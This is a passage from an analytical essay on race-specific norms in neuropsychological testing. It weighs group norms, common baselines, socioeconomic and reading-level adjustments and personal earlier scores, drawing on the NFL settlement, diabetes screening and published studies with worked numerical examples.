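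Given that target, the group's priority is to keep the rate of false positives low and equal for everyone. Wrongly diagnosing healthy people with brain disease harms them and their families. Under the earlier norms, this happened much more often to Black people.

Critics usually reply that a lower expected score also hides real illness. Gasquoine (2009) objected that the effect of race norms on false negatives was unknown. Norman and colleagues answer that every demographic correction has this drawback. Lowering the expected score for a 75-year-old, or for someone who left school early, also makes disease harder to detect, and clinicians accept that. They expected their norms to detect illness about equally well in both groups, but they had no data on ill people. In the earlier two-group example, a separate baseline did make detection equal, but it missed 50 per cent of B's ill members instead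 of 31 per cent. Treating healthy people equally does not settle whether those additional missed cases are acceptable.

Norman and colleagues also have a practical reason for preferring group-specific norms. Gasquoine preferred to estimate each patient's earlier ability individually and use that estimate to interpret scores from the ordinary tables. Norman and colleagues point out that psychologists have no agreed way of doing this, and that Gasquoine himself acknowledged how little evidence supports it. They expect that different examiners would reach very different conclusions about the same minority patient. A crude correction applied to everyone in the same way at least gives consistent results.

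### Local norms that found more impairment

Lowering the expected score for a group does not always reduce the number of ill people a test finds. Gouse, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Generating fair, reliable, and accurate neuropsychological test norms for people with HIV*, tested 114 adults without HIV and 102 with it in Khayelitsha, a poor community in Cape Town where about one resident in twenty has 12 or more years of schooling. All of them spoke Xhosa at home. The researchers scored everyone against the American test publishers' norms, the simple averages of the local healthy group, and regression equations that predicted a healthy local person's score from age, sex and education, but not race.

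On the American norms, the healthy group averaged below the expected score on every test, and 3.4 standard deviations below it on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility. With the usual cut-offs, almost everyone counted as impaired, whether or not they had HIV. To compare the three methods fairly, the researchers set each one's cut-offs so that about 15 per cent of the healthy group counted as impaired.

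| Norms | Healthy people classed as impaired | People with HIV classed as impaired |
|---|---|---|
| American publishers' | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| Local averages | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| Local equations (age, sex, education) | 15.8% | 43.1% |

The equations identified about twice as many impaired patients as simple averages did at the same false-positive rate. One reason is that the patients had more schooling than the healthy group (11.3 years against 10.5) and included many more women, so simple averages often set their expected scores too low. On a test of naming fruits and vegetables, for example, the patients scored slightly better than the healthy group before adjustment and a third of a standard deviation worse after it.

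Gouse and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check the 43 per cent against. They cite a meta-analysis that puts the prevalence of HIV-related cognitive disorders at about 45 per cent, but estimates in the individual studies they cite range from under 5 to 80 per cent. Some of the increase may also be an artefact. The researchers fitted the equations to the 114 people in the healthy group, so the predictions are more accurate for those people than for anyone new. The larger errors for new people would put some extra patients below the cut-off.

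The study is good evidence for local reference samples and weaker evidence for race-norming. Adjusting for age and education can separate the ill from the healthy more sharply because it changes the order of people within a racial group, which a fixed allowance for race does not. Ethnicity may still matter within South Africa. In *Neuropsychological Test Norms for the Assessment of HIV-Associated Neurocognitive Impairment*, a second set of South African norms, ethnicity accounted for 1 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores on tests of memory and speed, and education for 3 to 15 per cent.

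### The argument from prediction

The economist Charles Manski makes a more general case for using race. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), he argues that a doctor who wants to do the best for her patients should use every observed characteristic that helps predict their risks, and that leaving race out harms patients of all races.

In his notation, *x* stands for the characteristics that doctors routinely use, such as age and weight, and *z* for an additional characteristic, here race. *P*ₓ is the risk of disease among people with the same *x*, and *P*ₓ𝓏 is the risk among people with the same *x* and *z*. Suppose a test costs 1 unit and finding the disease is worth 70. Testing someone with risk *P* gains 70*P* − 1 on average, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent.

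Suppose that, among people of the same age and weight, half belong to a group with a 1 per cent risk and half to a group with a 2 per cent risk. A doctor who ignores group assigns everyone a risk of 1.5 per cent and tests them all, for an average gain of 0.05 units. A doctor who uses group tests only the second half, who gain 0.4 units each, while the rest gain nothing, so the average is 0.2. The first group also does better, because testing them would have meant a net loss of 0.3 units each. If the two risks were 2 and 3 per cent, both doctors would test everybody and group would make no difference. Using group therefore sometimes improves decisions and, provided the risks are accurate, never makes them worse.

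Critics of using race in medicine often object that it is a social category and not a cause of disease. Manski thinks both points are irrelevant to prediction. Doctors ask about breast cancer in a woman's close relatives without knowing how much of the link comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings. He accepts that measurements of DNA and environment may one day make race unnecessary. Until then, he wants anyone who would leave it out to explain why using other personal characteristics is acceptable, and to show that the social benefit of omitting race outweighs the harm to care.

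Manski's mathematics is sound, and the dispute is over its assumptions. He assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that the decision-maker is trying to do what is best for the patient, which does not describe a defendant contesting a claim. The predicted outcome must also be the right one. Manski quotes a warning from Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues that health algorithms often predict a biased proxy for what they should predict, and that changing the input variables does not fix this.

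### Diabetes screening: better predictions, small gains

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults to predict who has diabetes from age and body mass index, without race. Among everyone to whom the model gave a risk of 1 per cent, about 1 per cent had the disease, but among the Asian Americans in that group about 2 per cent did. The model underestimated their risk because Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, and it gives both the same prediction.

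*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples using the usual screening threshold of 1.5 per cent risk. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 has a race-blind estimate of 1.15 per cent and is not tested, though the true risk is close to 2 per cent. A 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 has an estimate of 1.9 per cent and is tested, though the true risk is 1.3 per cent. Coots and colleagues found that adding race removed the error, while adding income, waist size, family history and several other factors did not.

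The benefit was nevertheless small. If a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race to the model was worth about $1.50 per person. The gain was $7.77 for Asian Americans, $1.60 for white Americans and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic Americans.

Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that a better estimate does not change the advice. The two models gave the same recommendation to 84 per cent of Asian, 93 per cent of white, 96 per cent of Hispanic and 97 per cent of Black patients. Those whose advice did change were close to the threshold, where being tested and not being tested are by definition about equally good. Among the 16 per cent of Asian patients affected, the average gain was worth about half the price of a test. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefit may not justify using race if doing so causes real harm, such as a loss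 of trust in doctors. Manski was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but his requirement that the social benefit exceed the harm is easier to meet here than he implies.

The result depends on the threshold being the point of indifference, where a test is worth exactly what it costs. If the country could screen only the riskiest half of adults, the threshold would be about 6 per cent, and a person just under it would miss a test worth more than three times its cost. Coots and colleagues estimate that the gain to minorities from including race would then be about ten times as large. Compensation cut-offs are even further from indifference. In the worked example from the NFL settlement, a shift of five T-score points cost the player $475,000.

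### Why better prediction may not lead to race norms

Manski's argument supports a different procedure from race norms, though it is often taken as a defence of them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues want the model to use race to estimate risk, and then to apply one risk threshold to everyone. Error rates then differ between groups. With a threshold of 1.5 per cent, screening misses 1.7 per cent of white people with diabetes and under 0.1 per cent of Asian people with diabetes. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk of only 0.9 per cent and refuse Asian patients with a risk of 2.4 per cent, which is worse for both groups. Heaton's group, by contrast, treats equal error rates among healthy people as the main purpose of norms.

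The difference matters if the illness is more common in one group. In the two-group example, a given raw score is weaker evidence of illness in B than in A, by a factor of about 2.1 in the odds. If the people tested in both groups are equally likely to be ill, the best prediction agrees with a separate baseline for each group. If the odds of illness before testing are higher in B by that same factor, the same raw score means the same risk in both groups, and a common baseline is correct.

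Letang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress pathways*, note that Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia are more common among minorities in later life. How much of the race adjustment a predictive model would keep depends on the size of this difference among people who come for testing. Norms built only from healthy people contain no information about that difference.

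### When a proxy is good enough

Heaton's group agrees with its critics that race itself is unlikely to cause differences in adult cognition. Norman and colleagues treat race as a proxy for the quality of schooling, income, discrimination and familiarity with tests. They argue that a proxy can still reduce error until somebody measures the real causes.

That holds only if race adds information to what the examiner already knows, and on present evidence it often does. In Marrie and colleagues' small reference sample, adding race raised the share of variation explained on the processing-speed test from 15 to 21 per cent. Letang and colleagues studied 970 Americans aged 22 to 36, who were too young for dementia to explain their scores. Income, education and stress accounted for only part of the gap between Black and white participants in memory and executive function.

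A proxy that reduces error for a group can increase it for some members. Suppose a woman in group B went to excellent schools, and her score when healthy equals the average in group A. If she becomes ill, a test using A's baseline has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with 31 per cent using B's. Members of B whose schools were worse than the group's average will still be wrongly classed as impaired too often. The proxy works best when members of a group have had similar lives, but racial groups in the United States include people with very different ones.

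The reference sample must also be healthy and similar to the people who will be assessed against it. The San Diego participants all lived in one area, and few were over 60 or had less than ten years of schooling, so Norman and colleagues advise caution when applying the norms to such people. If a sample's scores are too low, the norms will be too lenient. *Normative data and change scores on the CERAD Word List* (2026) gives an example unrelated to race. On existing norms for a word-memory test, 16 per cent of a new sample of older Americans should have fallen below a delayed-recall cut-off, but only 6.9 per cent did. The new sample was unusually healthy, which would explain some of the shortfall, but people whom specialists had diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment also scored close to the average on those norms. If Black volunteers have seen doctors less often and more of them have undiagnosed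 illness, race-specific norms will also be too lenient.

Letang and colleagues review evidence that long exposure to stress, including stress from discrimination, harms brain regions needed for memory. If norms are based on people who have lived with that stress, its effects become part of the norm, even when the sample is perfectly screened. This may be correct for a claim about football injuries, since the league should pay only for what football did. But a doctor deciding whether a patient needs help with his memory has no reason to leave out harm from other causes.

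## The case for one standard for everyone

Opponents of race norms want an examiner to expect the same score from two people of the same age and schooling, whatever their race. Katherine Possin, Elena Tsoy and Charles Windon of the University of California, San Francisco, made this case in JAMA Neurology in December 2020. Gasquoine had raised many of the same objections in 2009, writing that racial groups have no scientific definition, that norms for them draw attention away from the causes of the gap in scores, and that people could use the norms to justify treating the groups unequally. The objections differ in strength, and several would apply to any set of norms.

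### What a racial category contains

Manly (2006), in *Deconstructing Race and Ethnicity*, shows how loosely researchers define American racial categories. Some studies count only people born in the United States as African American, while others include immigrants from Africa and the West Indies. The categories also change over time. In the early twentieth century, the US Public Health Service classified Slavs, Hebrews and Nordics as separate races. Freedman and Manly, in *Use of Normative Data and Measures of Performance Validity and Symptom Validity*, point out that "Asian" covers people with different languages, religions and school systems, and norms built from one group may not suit someone with parents from two different groups.

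The quality of schooling also varies widely within a racial category. Among the older people Manly's team studied, 47 per cent of Black participants read at a lower level than their years of schooling would suggest, compared with 18 per cent of white participants. Many Black Americans of that generation had attended segregated schools in the South, which received less money than white schools. A race norm adjusts the scores of the other 53 per cent by the same amount, although their reading did not fall below the level their schooling would suggest.

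Group labels from one country can fail badly in another. In *Neuropsychological Test Norms for the Assessment of HIV-Associated Neurocognitive Impairment*, researchers scored healthy South Africans on American norms that corrected for age, education, sex and race. These norms classed 62.2 per cent of them as impaired, while norms built in South Africa classed 15 per cent, the expected share. But the South African norms also corrected for race, and for the language of the test, so the study supports narrower comparison groups rather than a single standard.

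Some critics object to the concept of race behind the norms. The anthropologists Canada and Carter argue in Scientific American that race norming depends on a belief that race is binary and biological. Possin notes that people are 99.9 per cent alike in their DNA and that the remaining differences do not follow racial lines. Heaton's group would not dispute this, since it treats race as a proxy for schooling and income. But the tables are still binary, and someone who sees one column for Black people and another for white people may conclude that the gap is biological, a risk that Jerjes and Harding also raise.

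A badly defined category can still predict scores. Years of schooling are a crude measure too, as Manly's reading results show, and few critics want to stop adjusting for them. The objection is strongest for people the reference sample did not cover, such as Black immigrants from Haiti, because there is no evidence that the allowance fits them.

### Who was in the reference sample

Gasquoine also thought there were far too many racial and ethnic groups to build norms for each. Norms divided into five age bands, three levels of schooling and two sexes have 30 cells, so at 50 people per cell, every new group would require 1,500 healthy volunteers. Regression needs fewer, but *Mayo's Older African Americans Normative Studies* (Ivnik, Willis and colleagues, 2005) had only 309 volunteers over the age of 55.

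The people who volunteer may also be unrepresentative. Freedman and Manly give the example of testing only on weekdays between nine and five, which leaves out many people with full-time jobs. If a community distrusts the research institution, recruiters may reach only people on the fringes of that community. Readers often cannot check who took part. *A world view*, a review of research on people who notice their own memory getting worse, cites a finding that only 36 per cent of neuropsychological studies reported participants' race or ethnicity, and only 20 per cent reported the language of testing.

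Undiagnosed illness in the healthy sample is a more serious problem. Suppose that, in the two-group example, one in ten people in B's supposedly healthy sample has the illness. This lowers the sample's mean and widens its spread, so B's own cut-off drops from 30 to 27 on A's T scale. The test then detects 38 per cent of ill people in B instead of 50 per cent.

Samples of white people also contain undiagnosed illness, so a common baseline drawn from them would be too lenient. The error is larger in a baseline drawn from Black people only if their samples contain more undiagnosed illness. This is plausible because Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to get a timely diagnosis of dementia. Screening volunteers over several years, as Daniel and colleagues did, reduces the error.

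Old norms are also too lenient, whatever their racial make-up. Freedman and Manly estimate that average IQ scores rise by about 0.3 points a year. If the tests in the NFL settlement behave like IQ tests, which is uncertain, tables published in 2004 would have been at least 3 T-score points too lenient by 2019.

### When disadvantage becomes the norm

Separate norms build the effects of poor schooling and medical care into the expected score. Manly objects that they leave the gap between groups "unexplained, unexamined". Possin told KCRW, a California radio station, that race is a "crude Band Aid solution" used in place of measuring the causes.

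Manly and Echemendia (2007), in *Race-specific norms*, use high blood pressure as a model for the issue. It is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, but doctors do not set a higher threshold for Black patients. A higher threshold would leave more people untreated and at risk of a stroke. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because doctors can choose a blood-pressure threshold by looking at who later has a stroke or dies, but a memory score has no such reference point when the goal is to detect a person's decline from an earlier level that nobody measured.

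Manly accepts demographic adjustment for diagnosing cognitive impairment. She and Freedman describe an 85-year-old African American woman with eight years of schooling whose doctor wants to know whether she has mild cognitive impairment. Comparing her with white women of the same age and schooling could lead to a wrong diagnosis. They would compare her with healthy African American women of the same age, schooling and region who do not go on to develop dementia. They reject demographic adjustment for predicting how well someone will cope with daily life, because the demands of banking or reading a bus timetable don't change with a person's schooling.

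The objection has less force in a compensation claim, but even there norms can hide harm that the defendant caused. If repeated blows to the head do more damage to a brain already weakened by untreated high blood pressure, a baseline that lowers the expected score because of the blood pressure may hide some of the damage from football.

### What a missed case costs

Manly and Echemendia describe a second common complaint, that more lenient cut-offs for minorities deny them services they need. This complaint is stronger when missed cases do more harm relative to false alarms and when more of the people tested are ill. At the error rates in the two-group example, if half the people tested are ill, the common baseline does less harm than separate ones as long as a missed case is at least half as bad as a false alarm. If only one in ten is ill, the common baseline does less harm only when a missed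 case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

Men who apply for dementia compensation are more likely to be ill than people screened at random, and a missed case can cost a family hundreds of thousands of dollars. A false positive costs the league money, but it can also frighten a healthy man and his family. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for the settlement than for routine screening of healthy people in their sixties.

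Some prosecutors in death-penalty cases have sought a similar adjustment. The US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in 2002, and an IQ of about 70 or below is one of the usual criteria. Sanger (2015), in the American University Law Review, describes prosecutors who argue that IQ tests underestimate minority defendants and that courts should raise their scores. Adding five points to a score of 68 would put a man above the usual limit, and the state could then execute him. Freedman and Manly explain that this misuses the adjustment, because an IQ score shows where someone stands in the whole population of his age, so experts do not correct it for race.

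### A norm for clinicians, applied by rule

Defenders of race norms rely on the judgement of the clinicians who use them. In *A Joint Statement by the Sports Neuropsychology Society* (2022), the Sports Neuropsychology Society and the National Academy of Neuropsychology called norms that include race acceptable practice, but said that clinicians must decide which norms to use for each patient.

The settlement left little room for that judgement. The NFL commissioner, Roger Goodell, said that the league had no part in selecting the clinicians who made the day-to-day decisions. But The Nation's *So What the Hell Is Race Norming?* pointed out that the programme that chose and paid them had a manual recommending the full demographic correction. According to UCSF, clinicians at its Memory and Aging Center, where Possin works, recognised that the programme used race-based norms and declined to join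 it.

Possin's criticism goes beyond race. She opposes any "plug-and-play" formula of test scores and wants a diagnosis to rest on the patient's history, changes in daily life, a neurological examination and laboratory findings. She says the dementias that follow repeated head injuries often cause changes in personality and behaviour, changes that standard cognitive tests may miss.

*Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* (Alosco, Barr and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. The study tested 170 former college and professional players, most of whom had noticed problems with their thinking. The researchers used norms that did not adjust for race and counted an area of ability as impaired if at least two scores in it were 35 or lower. Only 21.2 per cent of the men were impaired in memory, 12.1 per cent in attention and speed, and 7.1 per cent in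 executive function. Some of the men without impairment were probably healthy but worried about their memory, so the figures do not show how many ill men the tests missed.

Removing race from the formula does not answer this criticism, because examiners are still bound by a formula. The 2022 plan kept the counts of low scores. It also barred norms and estimates based on race, "whether Black or white", and any appeal based on race, according to Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*. This protected Black players from race-based appeals by the league, but it also stopped examiners from choosing whether to use race-based norms.

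### Which common baseline?

Someone still has to decide whose scores set the common baseline. The simplest choice is to use the majority's norms for everyone. AACN considers it inadequate to compare everyone with a white group, and doing so makes one group's schooling the definition of normal.

A pooled reference sample includes every group, usually in proportion to its share of the population or of the volunteers. Gasquoine preferred these combined norms. Publishers of the main IQ tests match their samples to the census, so a score shows where a person stands in the whole country. Pluck notes that someone who is average for their background can still look abnormal on such norms.

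A researcher can also weight the sample so that each group counts equally, whatever its size. This stops the largest group from dominating the result, but the weighted sample no longer matches the makeup of the real population.

The two-group example, with its gap of half a standard deviation, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The cut-off is always 1.5 standard deviations below the baseline's mean. Group B makes up 15 per cent of the pooled sample, close to the 14 per cent share of African Americans (504 of 3,602 people) in the norms for the test battery used at US Alzheimer's centres.

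When B makes up 15 per cent of the pooled group, the pooled mean is 0.075 standard deviations below A's. The pooled standard deviation is 1.016 times A's, because combining two groups with different means spreads the scores out. The cut-off is therefore 0.075 + 1.5 × 1.016 = 1.60 standard deviations below A's mean, a T score of 34. With equal weights, the pooled mean is 0.25 below A's and the standard deviation is 1.031 times A's, so the cut-off is 1.80 below A's mean, a T score of 32.

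| Common baseline | Cut-off on A's T scale | Healthy people classed as impaired, A / B | Ill people classed as impaired, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's norms for everyone | 35 | 6.7% / 15.9% | 50% / 69% |
| Pooled sample, 15% from B | 34 | 5.5% / 13.6% | 46% / 66% |
| Both groups weighted equally | 32 | 3.6% / 9.7% | 38% / 58% |

A person with a T score of 33 on A's norms is classified as impaired under the first two baselines and as healthy under the third. Weighting the groups equally reduces false positives in B by more than a third, but the test then misses 12 more of every 100 ill people in A. The pooled cut-off depends on how many members of B the researchers recruited, a number unrelated to anyone's health.

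*Addressing racial inequities in neuropsychological assessment requires international prescriptive standards*, a 2022 reply to an article by Desiree Byrd and Monica Rivera-Mindt, proposes another kind of common baseline, based on a reference sample of people from many countries who grew up without the main conditions known to harm cognition. This standard would describe how people should score, as the World Health Organization's child growth charts describe how children should grow. Studies in several countries found that when young children's basic health and nutritional needs were met, their development varied far more within populations than between them.

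 The children were under three, so the result may not hold for adults after decades of unequal schooling and work.

Such a standard would also be stricter. If people raised in good conditions average 0.3 standard deviations above A's mean, the cut-off rises to 38, and the test classes 11.5 per cent of healthy people in A and 24.2 per cent in B as impaired. The standard might suit a government measuring the effects of deprivation, but it would be a poor way to tell whether one person has declined.

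Evidence on which sample works better is limited. In *Clinical Manifestations*, researchers classified 717 older adults using two sets of norms, one from a sample that was 84 per cent white and the other from a small sample split roughly equally among four racial and ethnic groups. Categories based on the balanced sample matched later decline more closely in all four groups. The researchers also changed the method of adjustment, so the make-up of the sample may not explain the whole difference.

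### The extra false positives

Every common baseline in the table still gives group B more false positives than group A, which race norms were meant to prevent. Possin responds that a low score should not settle the diagnosis. Her colleague Bruce Miller, who directs the UCSF centre, points to biological markers for Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia, which can confirm or rule out a disease without cognitive test norms.

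A second check can remove most of the extra false positives. Suppose it correctly confirms nine in ten ill people and wrongly confirms one in five healthy ones, and its errors are unrelated to the test score. Among 1,000 healthy and 1,000 ill members of B, using A's norms instead of B's own would then identify 172 more ill people and produce 18 more false positives, down from 92 without the check.

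This depends on everyone getting the second check. Jerjes and Harding warn that access to brain scans, biological markers and specialists is unequal. A patient who is wrongly flagged by a screening test and waits a year for a specialist lives with the false result for that year. An app that gives its user only a score offers no second check.

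## The case for replacing race with measured causes or a personal baseline

A common baseline produces more false positives among Black people, while race norms make the same adjustment for a Black man from an excellent school as for one from a terrible school. Some neuropsychologists would therefore adjust scores for the factors that race stands in for, such as quality of schooling, instead of race itself. Others would compare each person's scores with their own earlier results.

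The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology adopted this position in 2021. In its *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor in Neuropsychological Test Norming*, a subcommittee of nine supported "the elimination of race as a variable" in norms, but warned that simply deleting race from the tables, or comparing everyone with a white group, would not solve the problem. The subcommittee included Marc Norman, lead author of the San Diego norms for Black and white adults, and Desiree Byrd, who has studied reading level in older Black Americans with Jennifer Manly.

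The subcommittee wanted researchers to identify the social, economic, educational and medical differences that race stands in for, measure each one, and estimate its effect on test scores. It accepted temporary solutions until then. Where a court or institution limits a clinician's choice of norms, as the NFL programme did, it asked the clinician to tell everyone involved what harm those norms can do and what the alternatives are.

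AACN promised a fuller paper after a review of the science, but it does not seem to have published one. In August 2026 the 2021 statement was still the only entry on race norms in AACN's *Position Papers and Policies*, although AACN had since issued papers on test security and on reviewing records in court cases. AACN's *Relevance 2050 Committee Structure*, which describes the initiative that produced the statement, lists subcommittees for students, authors, conferences and scholarships, but none for norms. The Sports Neuropsychology Society and National Academy of Neuropsychology, which defended race-inclusive norms in 2022, blamed the gap in scores on much the same causes as AACN did: income, schooling, language and health care. They disagreed with AACN about whether race may stand in for those causes until somebody measures them.

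### What a better prediction is worth

Measuring the causes of score differences can make a test better at telling ill people from healthy ones within a racial group, which a fixed allowance for race cannot do. The more accurately an examiner can predict a person's healthy score, the more clearly a drop below it stands out. If the predictors account for a share *R*² of the variation in healthy scores, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is √(1 − *R*²) times that of the scores themselves.

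The table assumes, as in the earlier two-group example, that the illness lowers scores by 1.5 standard deviations. The cut-off is 1.5 standard deviations of the prediction error below each person's predicted score, so 6.7 per cent of healthy people always fall below it. The 20 per cent for age, sex and education is the middle of the range in the Cologne hospital records. The other two shares assume correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 with the present score.

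| What the examiner uses to predict the score | Variation predicted | Ill people detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Age, sex and education | 20% | 57% |
| A test taken at school | 36% | 65% |
| A recent result on the same test | 64% | 84% |

These gains depend on the illness not changing the predictor, and on the predictor not being a sign of illness. Reading level can violate both conditions.

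### Reading level

A reading test comes closer than years of schooling to measuring what someone learned in school. Dotson, Kitner-Triolo and colleagues (2008), in *Literacy-Based Normative Data for Low Socioeconomic Status African Americans*, tested 529 Black adults in Baltimore, aged 30 to 64 and mostly poor. Reading scores and years of schooling had a correlation of only 0.36. After the researchers accounted for reading, years of schooling explained at most another 1.3 per cent of the variation on any test. After they accounted for schooling, reading explained another 2.4 to 19.7 per cent on every test except a simple speed test in which people connect numbers in order, where it made no difference.

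The researchers then divided their norms at a reading score of 40, roughly an eighth-grade level. A 50-year-old who reads below that level is compared with others who do, regardless of what diploma he has. However, 43 per cent of participants in the reference sample reported high blood pressure and 18 per cent major depression. The team corrected scores for these two conditions instead of excluding those people, which would have made the groups too small. Any effect that the corrections missed would make the norms too lenient.

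Everyone in the Baltimore sample was Black, so it cannot show how much reading ability accounts for the gap in test scores between Black and white people. Schneider, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Social Determinants of Health-Based Alternatives to Race-Based Cognitive Normative Models*, studied both groups in a sample of 2,392 adults without dementia or mild cognitive impairment, about 400 of whom were Black. They fitted six equations to the scores on each of 11 tests. All six included age and years of education, and they differed in which of race, reading score and current neighbourhood deprivation they added.

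Reading alone generally predicted memory and language scores better than race alone, but race alone was the better predictor of executive function. Neighbourhood added nothing useful once reading was in the equation. On every test except delayed word recall, the scores were at least 100 times as probable under the equation with all three variables as under any simpler one. Race therefore still helped predict scores after reading and neighbourhood were taken into account.

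The choice of equation mattered much more for Black participants than for white participants. With a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations below the expected score, the equations disagreed about 8.2 to 23.2 per cent of Black participants and 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of white participants. Schneider and colleagues warn that these percentages are based on small numbers.

In the two-group example, suppose reading accounts for only three fifths of the gap of half a standard deviation. Healthy members of B then average 0.2 standard deviations below their expected score, and 9.7 per cent of them fall below the cut-off, down from 15.9 per cent on A's norms but still above the 6.7 per cent in group A.

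Some researchers have tried to use reading level without recruiting a new reference sample. In *Self‐Reported Education vs. Grade‐Equivalent Reading Level*, a team tested 140 Spanish-speaking Latinos who were worried about their memory and scored each person twice with the same norms calculator, entering years of schooling the first time and reading grade the second. This saves money, but the calculator's weight for schooling came from data on years, and that weight may not be right for reading grades.

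### School, income and language

The place and date of someone's schooling have an advantage over reading level because illness can't change them. They also give some indication of the quality of that schooling. According to *Association of Timing of School Desegregation in the United States*, many states segregated their schools by law until 1954, and many schools resisted integration until the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Only a few studies have linked segregated schooling to cognition in old age.

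Region and family background leave much of the gap between Black and white participants' scores unexplained. *Race, Childhood Socioeconomic Status, and Region of Childhood Residence* puts race, childhood status and a Southern childhood into one equation. People who grew up in the South scored 2.84 points lower than others, while Black participants scored 9.11 points lower than white ones. *Early-Life Circumstances and Racial Disparities in Cognition Among US Older Adults* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider set of childhood conditions, including health, trauma and family relationships, for 9,015 Americans aged 50 and over. Black participants had generally had worse childhood conditions, especially in where they lived and in their education.

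Income and occupation are also too weak to explain the whole gap on some tests. *Lifetime Socioeconomic Status, Cognitive Decline, and Brain Characteristics* reports scores for 7,303 older adults. White participants were 0.87 standard deviations higher in lifetime social and economic status, 0.37 higher in memory and 0.81 higher in perceptual speed. For status alone to explain these gaps, an increase of one standard deviation in status would have to raise memory by 0.43 standard deviations and speed by 0.93. The memory figure is believable, but the speed figure is not, because it would leave almost no room for age or anything else to affect how fast people work.

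Adding poverty to an equation that already includes reading may not help much either. *Multiple influences on cognitive function* studied 987 Black adults from the same Baltimore project and found that accounting for literacy removed the influence of poverty and years of schooling on some of the tests. The effect of income also differs between groups. Letang and colleagues found that lower status was associated with stress and poorer cognition among young Black Americans, but they did not find this pattern among Hispanic Americans. An equation with one weight for income would fit one of these groups badly.

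Language is different because an examiner can often change the test. About 25.7 million people in the United States speak limited English (Martin 2026, *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*). In a national survey, neuropsychologists said the most pressing barriers to assessing them were a lack of suitable norms for Hispanic patients and a lack of tests in Spanish. Many patients take the tests through an interpreter, sometimes by telephone, and Martin found no experiment on whether telephone interpreting changes scores on demanding cognitive tasks. If a patient misunderstood the instructions, lowering his expected score would not show how good his memory is.

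### Estimating earlier ability from reading aloud

Clinicians also use reading to estimate a person's premorbid ability, as the NFL settlement did when it sorted men into three bands. The patient reads aloud words with irregular spellings, such as "yacht", which people can pronounce correctly only if they have learned them. People with early dementia often keep this skill while their memory fails. Test developers give the reading test and an IQ test to healthy people and fit an equation that predicts IQ scores from reading scores.

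The prediction is rough. If the two tests correlate at 0.75, the standard error of an estimated IQ is 15 × √(1 − 0.75²), or 9.9 points. A man with an estimate of 100 could plausibly have had an IQ between 81 and 119, a range that covers parts of all three settlement bands.

Brain disease and poor schooling both lower an IQ estimate based on reading. A stroke or a dementia that affects language impairs reading along with other abilities. If an illness lowers a man's memory score by 20 points and his estimated IQ by 8, his decline looks like 12 points. Poor schooling lowers the estimate before any illness begins. This does little harm on a test that depends on schooling, because a poorly schooled man would have scored low on it even when healthy. On a test where reading makes no difference, such as connecting numbers, the estimate sets his expected score too low and can hide a real loss. A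 clinician who sees only a low reading score cannot tell whether disease or schooling lowered it.

Jones, Proto and colleagues note in *Using the NAART to estimate WRAT-4 reading grade level* that few researchers had checked word-reading tests among African Americans or people with little income or schooling. The tests' estimates are most likely to be wrong for these people.

Low literacy may itself also be a warning sign. Work cited in *Semantic Intrusion Errors Overcome the Impact of Literacy and Educational Attainment* links better reading to a later onset of mild impairment and slower decline. Correcting for reading therefore discards some evidence of illness, as correcting for age does.

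### A person's own earlier scores

A test result from before the illness avoids most of these guesses. School and college athletes often take a computerised test before the season so that doctors can compare it with one taken after a concussion. Without that first result, doctors fall back on the test maker's norms. *Comparison of Urban versus Industry Normative Values* found that urban high-school athletes scored below those norms on their preseason tests. An athlete from such a school could recover fully and still be kept out of play because his usual score was below the norm.

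Scores also change by chance, so clinicians use a reliable-change formula to judge whether a drop is larger than healthy people usually show. A common version is

*RC* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *p*) / (*s*√(2(1 − *r*)))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two scores, *p* is the average gain that healthy people make on a second attempt, *s* is the standard deviation, and *r* is the correlation between healthy people's first and second scores. About 5 per cent of healthy people have an *RC* below −1.645.

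Take the memory test from the first section, with a mean of 40 words and a standard deviation of 8. Assume that *r* is 0.8 and that healthy people gain 2 words on a retest. A woman recalls 54 words at 60 and 46 words at 64. Her second result is a T score of 57.5, comfortably above average, so no set of norms would class her as impaired. The bottom of the formula is 8 × √0.4, or 5.06, and

*RC* = (46 − 54 − 2)/5.06 = −1.98

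By this formula she has declined. If the clinician ignores practice, the result is −1.58 and she has not.

Another standard method allows for luck on the first test, since people with very high scores tend to score closer to the mean the next time. It predicts that her second score will be 42 + 0.8 × (54 − 40), or 53.2, with a standard error of 8 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 4.8. Her actual score is 1.50 standard errors lower, a gap that again falls short of the cut-off. A payment rule that used earlier scores would have to specify the formula as carefully as the NFL settlement specified its T scores.

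Group means still affect this second method, but much less. If a healthy group averages 4 words lower (half a standard deviation), its members' expected second score is only (1 − 0.8) × 4, or 0.8 words, lower than that of people outside the group with the same first score. The effect of using race-specific means is therefore a fifth as large, provided that healthy people in both groups change at similar rates, as the volunteers at the US Alzheimer's centres roughly did.

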